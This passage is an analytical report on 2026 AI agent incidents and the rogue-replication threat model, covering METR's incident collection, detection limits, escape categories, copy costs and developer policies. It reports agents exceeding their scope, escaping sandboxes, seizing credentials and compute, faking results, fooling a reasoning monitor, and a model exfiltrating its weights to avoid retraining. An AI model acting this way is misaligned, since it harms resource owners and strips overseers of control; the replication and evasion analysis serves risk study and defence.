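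Reports also disagree on whether agents got into anything else. Cable and colleagues found no case in their second set of records in which agents reached information that wasn't already public. After a 48-hour investigation, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that agents had accessed staging environments, which are working copies of sites that developers use for testing (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). The two findings can both be true. Majid and colleagues add that the records left by some of the agents' methods are erased or inaccessible, so public data cannot rule out access to something sensitive.

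In most of these cases, as in the Hugging Face incident, the agent began with something that was already accessible, such as a misconfigured connection, a stray key or a free service. The clearest exception is Mythos Preview, which searched where it wasn't supposed to and found credentials that Anthropic had withheld from it. ROME's outside connection is probably another exception.

### METR's 44 incidents

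METR has the broadest collection. It gathered 44 incidents, at first for an assessment of several developers' models in February and March 2026, so the list predates the discoveries of that summer. To qualify, an agent had to take steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the origins:

- 18 came from METR's own capability tests.
- 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them from the card for Mythos Preview.
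- Three came from a post by OpenAI.
- Two came anonymously from companies that took part in the assessment.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the main objection to the experiments by Irregular and by Zhang and colleagues does not apply to the 24 published incidents. METR believes that most of these incidents happened in real use.

A model graded each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents had elements of both. In five, the agent's concealment could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

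The two scores don't separate agents that gained new access from agents that misused access they already had. Some gained new access, since the incidents include sandbox escapes and agents raising their own privileges, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Other incidents involved faked results, which require no new access. Therefore, 44 is an upper limit on the number of relevant cases in the collection.

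The collection also can't be counted as separate evidence from the cases above, because 13 of its incidents come from the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's large share of the incidents doesn't show that its models are worse than others, because Anthropic published more detail and METR could only collect what somebody had written down. METR chose its own 18 incidents after a quick review, keeping the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its tests.

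### Counting what people happened to find

Suppose agents make n runs and overstep in a share R of them. Somebody notices a share d of the oversteps and publishes a share q of those. The number of published incidents is then

K = n × R × d × q.

A collection of incidents gives K. Finding R also requires the other three, which nobody outside the companies knows for most of these cases. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

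After July 2026, d and q both rose. Anthropic reviewed its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and independent researchers began searching public archives for traces of agents. They found events from January, March, April, May and June, although the disclosures cluster in late summer. If a company had noticed 1% of its agents' oversteps before July and 10% afterwards, its published cases would have increased tenfold with no change in the agents. The rate of oversteps may also have risen, and the number of agents has, but a longer list of incidents doesn't establish either.

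The people affected were no better at noticing. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the activity. According to Albanese, Australia's government learned of its case from OpenAI about three months late.

Anthropic's second search, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, comes closest to being thorough. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample for judging how many the search would miss. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. These four were also probably easier to find than unknown incidents, because the people who designed the search knew what they looked like.

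Reviewers can also be misled. A new kind of monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim to be in a simulation fooled the monitor too. METR (2026) describes a related test in its June progress report, in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so the result is less worrying for models that reason in writing.

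METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones and rerun the models involved. That would improve d and q. Estimating R would also require a record of the runs in which an agent came across an open connection or a stray password and left it alone. Collections of incidents don't include those runs.

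## What an agent would need to keep going on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a stranger's container on Modal for about four days and controlled parts of Hugging Face's systems for about two. OpenAI supplied the processors that ran their models throughout. When a large share of the runs ended on 12 July, the agents in those runs stopped, despite any access they had gained elsewhere. To keep going without its developer, an agent would need a model it could run, somewhere to run it and a way to pay for it, and it would have to keep all three while people tried to take them away.

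Researchers study this possibility mainly through threat models, which describe step by step how a harm could happen. These models are arguments, so each step needs its own evidence.

### METR's rogue replication model

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It lays out a chain of steps in which an agent obtains a model's weights, buys or takes compute, avoids shutdown, and grows into a population of copies.

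Growth in the number of copies makes the rest of the chain much more worrying. Kinniment and colleagues argued in 2023 that large numbers of copies outside human control would make the possible harm much harder to bound, because even crude activities become serious at that scale. For example, a hundred thousand agents sending false invoices would be a problem for banks, while a single agent doing so would be a nuisance to a few accounts departments.

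| Link | What agents have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | Copied open models' weights or downloaded them from Hugging Face | Taking a closed model's weights from its developer |
| Obtain compute | Broke into test machines with GPUs; took over a Modal customer's container | Finding suitable GPU machines on the open internet |
| Pay for it or take it | Used other people's processors for days | Covering a copy's running costs |
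| Avoid shutdown | Regained lost access at OpenAI within eight days | Lasting for months while defenders search |
| Grow | Completed a chain of three copies on machines that researchers had rented | A population that grows outside a test |

All these demonstrations came after METR's post. But they are poor evidence about one agent's chance of completing the whole chain, because they involved different agents in different places, and researchers had removed many of the other difficulties from the tests.

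*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) approaches the question through the length of tasks. It estimates that autonomous replication requires the ability to do tasks that take a person weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of task agents can manage doubles roughly every four months. By December 2026, four doublings would give

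2 h 17 min × 2⁴ ≈ 36.5 hours,

which is most of a working week. One or two more would reach "weeks", so on this measure the threshold is months away if the trend has held. The measure is a generous one, though. An agent with only one copy of itself can't afford to fail half the time, and success at programming tasks is limited evidence about staying hidden or earning a living.

### Open and closed weights

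Obtaining an open-weight model's weights takes little more than a download, and the developer can't recall the files afterwards. Cutting a copy off from the internet wouldn't necessarily stop it, since the copies in Pan and colleagues' tests could keep running on a local network alone.

An agent that uses an open model gives up some ability, but not much. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report, citing outside data, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. At that gap, an open model would be able to do within a year what the best closed model does today.

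A closed model's weights sit on its developer's computers, and an agent would have to take or recreate them to keep going on its own. Air and colleagues add that the most capable models may need specialised machines, so even an agent that had the weights might have nowhere to run them. They also think an agent might get around these barriers by using another model in place of its own, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in their tests, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

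There is some evidence that a model would try to take its own weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, who fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The experiment tested willingness under controlled conditions, in a model that is now old, and does not show whether a developer's security would hold.

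A replicating agent faces much smaller obstacles if a person releases it on purpose, which Air and colleagues treat as a separate threat. That person can supply the weights, the starting machine, the accounts and the money. The agent then has human grants for most of the chain, at least at first, but the person may be unable to recall the copies.

### Accounts and identity

An agent that rents compute openly needs an account, which can usually be traced to a person. Some services check identity, as in RepliBench's tasks. Smaller obstacles also matter, such as the price of the phone number Claude Mythos 5 needed.

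During 2026, companies began to let agents past some of these hurdles with their users' consent. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced on 30 April that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, register domain names and put applications online. It designed the process with the payments company Stripe:

1. The user signs in to Stripe and asks the agent to build something.
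2. The agent searches a catalogue of services and chooses what it needs. The user needn't know that the services exist.
3. Stripe vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then opens an account for the user and returns a credential that the agent can use.
4. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number.

A human must accept Cloudflare's terms of service and may have to add a payment card, but no other step needs a human. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider, so the limit doesn't cap the user's total bill. Oddly, someone who already has a Cloudflare account must approve the agent's access to it, while a new user gets an account automatically.

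The user and Cloudflare have both consented here, but only in general terms. Like shell access, the arrangement grants the agent the means to get other things, and the user may not know what those are until they are billed for them.

Payment companies have been more cautious. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November, at first for adult subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a security check. OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within limits on amount, category or time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes an earlier agreement between the two companies that would let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide which purchases need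 approval. Visa and OpenAI say the same system could one day let programming agents buy compute. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions.

None of this makes an agent much more independent. Each account belongs to a person or business that gets the bill and can close the account, and Visa handles fraud detection and refunds in its scheme. The weaker safeguard is a provider's ability to spot suspicious sign-ups. Until recently, a provider had some reason to be suspicious when a program filled in its sign-up form. If agents routinely open accounts for their users, that sign becomes much less useful, and the provider has to rely on whoever vouched for the user.

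### The price of one copy

Palisade's experiments make it possible to estimate what a copy would cost to run. Air and colleagues gave rental prices in May 2026 for the processors that their copies used. If c is the hourly price, the cost of running one copy without a break for an average month of 730 hours is

C = 730 × c.

| Model | Processors | Price per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
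| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 |

A thousand copies of the smaller model would therefore cost between $730,000 and $1.46 million a month, not counting storage or data transfer. Stripe's default limit of $100 would cover 50 to 100 hours on one A100, or roughly two to four days a month.

A copy that earns an average of e dollars an hour can support itself only if e is greater than c, in which case it can also save towards another copy. If e is less than c, every extra copy makes the shortage worse.

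An honest copy might struggle to earn more than the one or two dollars an hour it needs, even though human workers in rich countries cost far more. Its model is free to everyone, so a customer could rent the same processor, run the same model and get the same work at cost. This pushes e down towards c for any agent that has nothing to offer beyond an open model. The copy would also spend part of its time maintaining itself, which no customer pays for. Fraud isn't subject to this competition in the same way, but its victims complain to banks and the police.

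The evidence on whether agents can get money is mixed. The strongest models did comparatively well at it in RepliBench's artificial tasks, but Mythos 5 failed to get any on the live internet. Neither result measures steady income, which a copy would need. The UK AI Security Institute also found that people increasingly entrust agents with activities such as transferring assets, so an agent may have access to other people's money well before it can earn its own.

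An agent that takes compute leaves the owner with the bill, so the price in the table measures how much the owner stands to lose by not noticing. Smaller machines cost less and attract less attention, but a model on Zhou and Freeman's television boxes was too slow for most paid work. Powerful home computers fall between these extremes. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B is within the size that the research group Epoch AI considers feasible to run on a leading consumer graphics card.

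### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports use "rogue AI" and "escape" for events that differ widely in how much independence an agent gained. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He writes that the first two have already happened, while the other two remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". He worries that without these distinctions, people will overreact to some events and be complacent about others.

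His main example, the Hugging Face incident, included both types that have happened. The agents broke out when they reached the internet from a sandbox meant to prevent it, and broke in when they entered Hugging Face's systems. The two can also occur separately, as in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where the models broke in without having to break out.

An agent that has broken out may still be running on its developer's processors, in which case the developer can stop it by ending the run. Full escape is most naturally understood as the model running somewhere the developer doesn't control, so the developer can no longer stop it this way. Palisade's chain of copies was not a full escape, because the researchers controlled all four machines.

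Infiltration would be different because an agent already working inside an AI company has model weights, processors and electricity nearby, and the company pays for the electricity. If the agent could start a hidden run there, often called a rogue deployment, it wouldn't need to earn money or rent a server. Its main remaining difficulty would be avoiding shutdown. The closest agents are known to have come to this was on 19 July, when they started their own containers in a cluster in OpenAI's cloud but lost control of the cluster in less than a day.

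80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a model trained to convince people it has solved a problem might start a hidden run merely to get more compute for a difficult assignment, without any wish for freedom. Such a run could end when the assignment does, which would make it easier to deal with than a copy that was trying to keep itself running.

### Whether a copy could last

Several things make lasting independence harder. A copy costs money to run every hour, and it leaves traces such as large transfers and busy processors. Its opponents also have far more compute, so a cloud provider can run stronger models on thousands of machines to look for a copy running an older open model on one processor. Hugging Face already used language models in its defence in July.

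*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), on Schneier's blog, reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's test this summer, Mythos 5 did not solve its challenge in any of the runs with unsanctioned behaviour. It was stopped by a mixture of human vigilance, platforms' defences and running out of tokens, which cost money and were limited by a budget somebody else had set.

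Those who take the threat seriously reply that stolen compute costs the agent nothing, that many copies are harder to remove than one, and that clean-up is slow. How much this matters depends on a race between copying and removal. Let L be the average time a copy runs before somebody removes it, and s the average time it needs to produce another copy. Each copy then leaves about

R = L / s

successors, and the population grows if R is greater than 1. With an hour for each copy and the ten-day detection time that Air and colleagues cite, R would be 240, which would be an explosion.

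That figure leaves out the search for suitable machines, which Air and colleagues suspect is the main bottleneck. If the search took 20 days on average, R would be 0.5 and each generation would be half the size of the last. Palisade didn't measure the search time, so its results are compatible with both rapid growth and a population that dies out. The formula is more useful to defenders, because it implies that doubling the time a copy needs to find a machine reduces R as much as halving the time defenders take to find the copy.

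The argument from numbers is sound up to a point. If defenders find each copy with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies survives is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The copies would run the same model and tend to behave alike, so a method that found one would probably find many. However, Air and colleagues saw agents set up copies in different ways, which would make such a method less reliable. They rightly conclude that a spreading population has "no single off switch". The same is true of ordinary computer worms, which people have to remove machine by machine.

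*The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, arguing that shutting down servers would become ineffective and that copies better at hiding or earning money would displace the rest. This selection requires differences that copies pass on. Exact copies of a weights file have no such differences, but an agent's notes and harness can change from one generation to the next, as the debugging notes did in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. Selection is therefore possible in principle, though a chain of three would be too short to show much of it.

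Growth may not require new processors, because instructions that spread from agent to agent would run on compute that other people were already paying for. Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green on the instructions that OpenAI's agents left for each other. Green says that if the shared package store were replaced with email or shared documents, and the sandboxed agents with people's personal agents, the result would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Researchers demonstrated a self-spreading prompt of this kind in 2024, according to Air and colleagues. Such a worm would depend on agents following strangers' instructions, and Astra's results in OpenAI's message-board test suggest that training can reduce this. A provider could also change or withdraw the model that all the infected agents use, so the worm would be much less independent than a copy of an open model.

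The events of 2026 weakened the sceptics' case most on detection. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the systems can do. During the July clean-up, OpenAI overlooked one version of its research models for six days, even though it was on the company's own machines. A copy on a badly managed server elsewhere might last for weeks. But that is still far short of a population that pays its own costs or keeps finding new hosts, and present evidence favours the sceptics on whether agents could achieve that.

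### Replication in developers' safety policies

The largest developers used to treat a model's ability to replicate as enough reason for stronger precautions. Pan and colleagues quote Anthropic's version of the test, which measured a model's progress towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving humans and surviving "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". This test is much easier to pass than METR's chain because it assumes that nobody tries to stop the model.

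Both developers have since given replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that reaching the checkpoint did not by itself make the policy's ASL-3 safeguards necessary.

In 2025, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication to a research category, which OpenAI uses for abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI therefore considers replication not ready to serve as a test for release, which is a weaker claim than saying it is safe.

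Both changes are defensible. A copy does little damage merely by existing, and a policy can deal separately with the hacking or fraud that would make it dangerous. Holding back a closed model also achieves less when people can already download an open one that copies itself.

The timing is harder to defend, since the Claude models' success in Palisade's test rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. Kinniment and colleagues' argument about scale is also a reason not to judge each ability separately, because crude fraud that is tolerable from one agent may not be from a hundred thousand. Closed weights are still the strongest barrier to replication for the most capable models. Dropping replication as a trigger for strict security rules matters little if a model has to meet those rules for another reason, such as its hacking skill. Otherwise, a developer could end up with a model that is very good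 at copying weights and whose own weights are poorly guarded. Tying the security of a model's weights to its replication results would address this without delaying any release.
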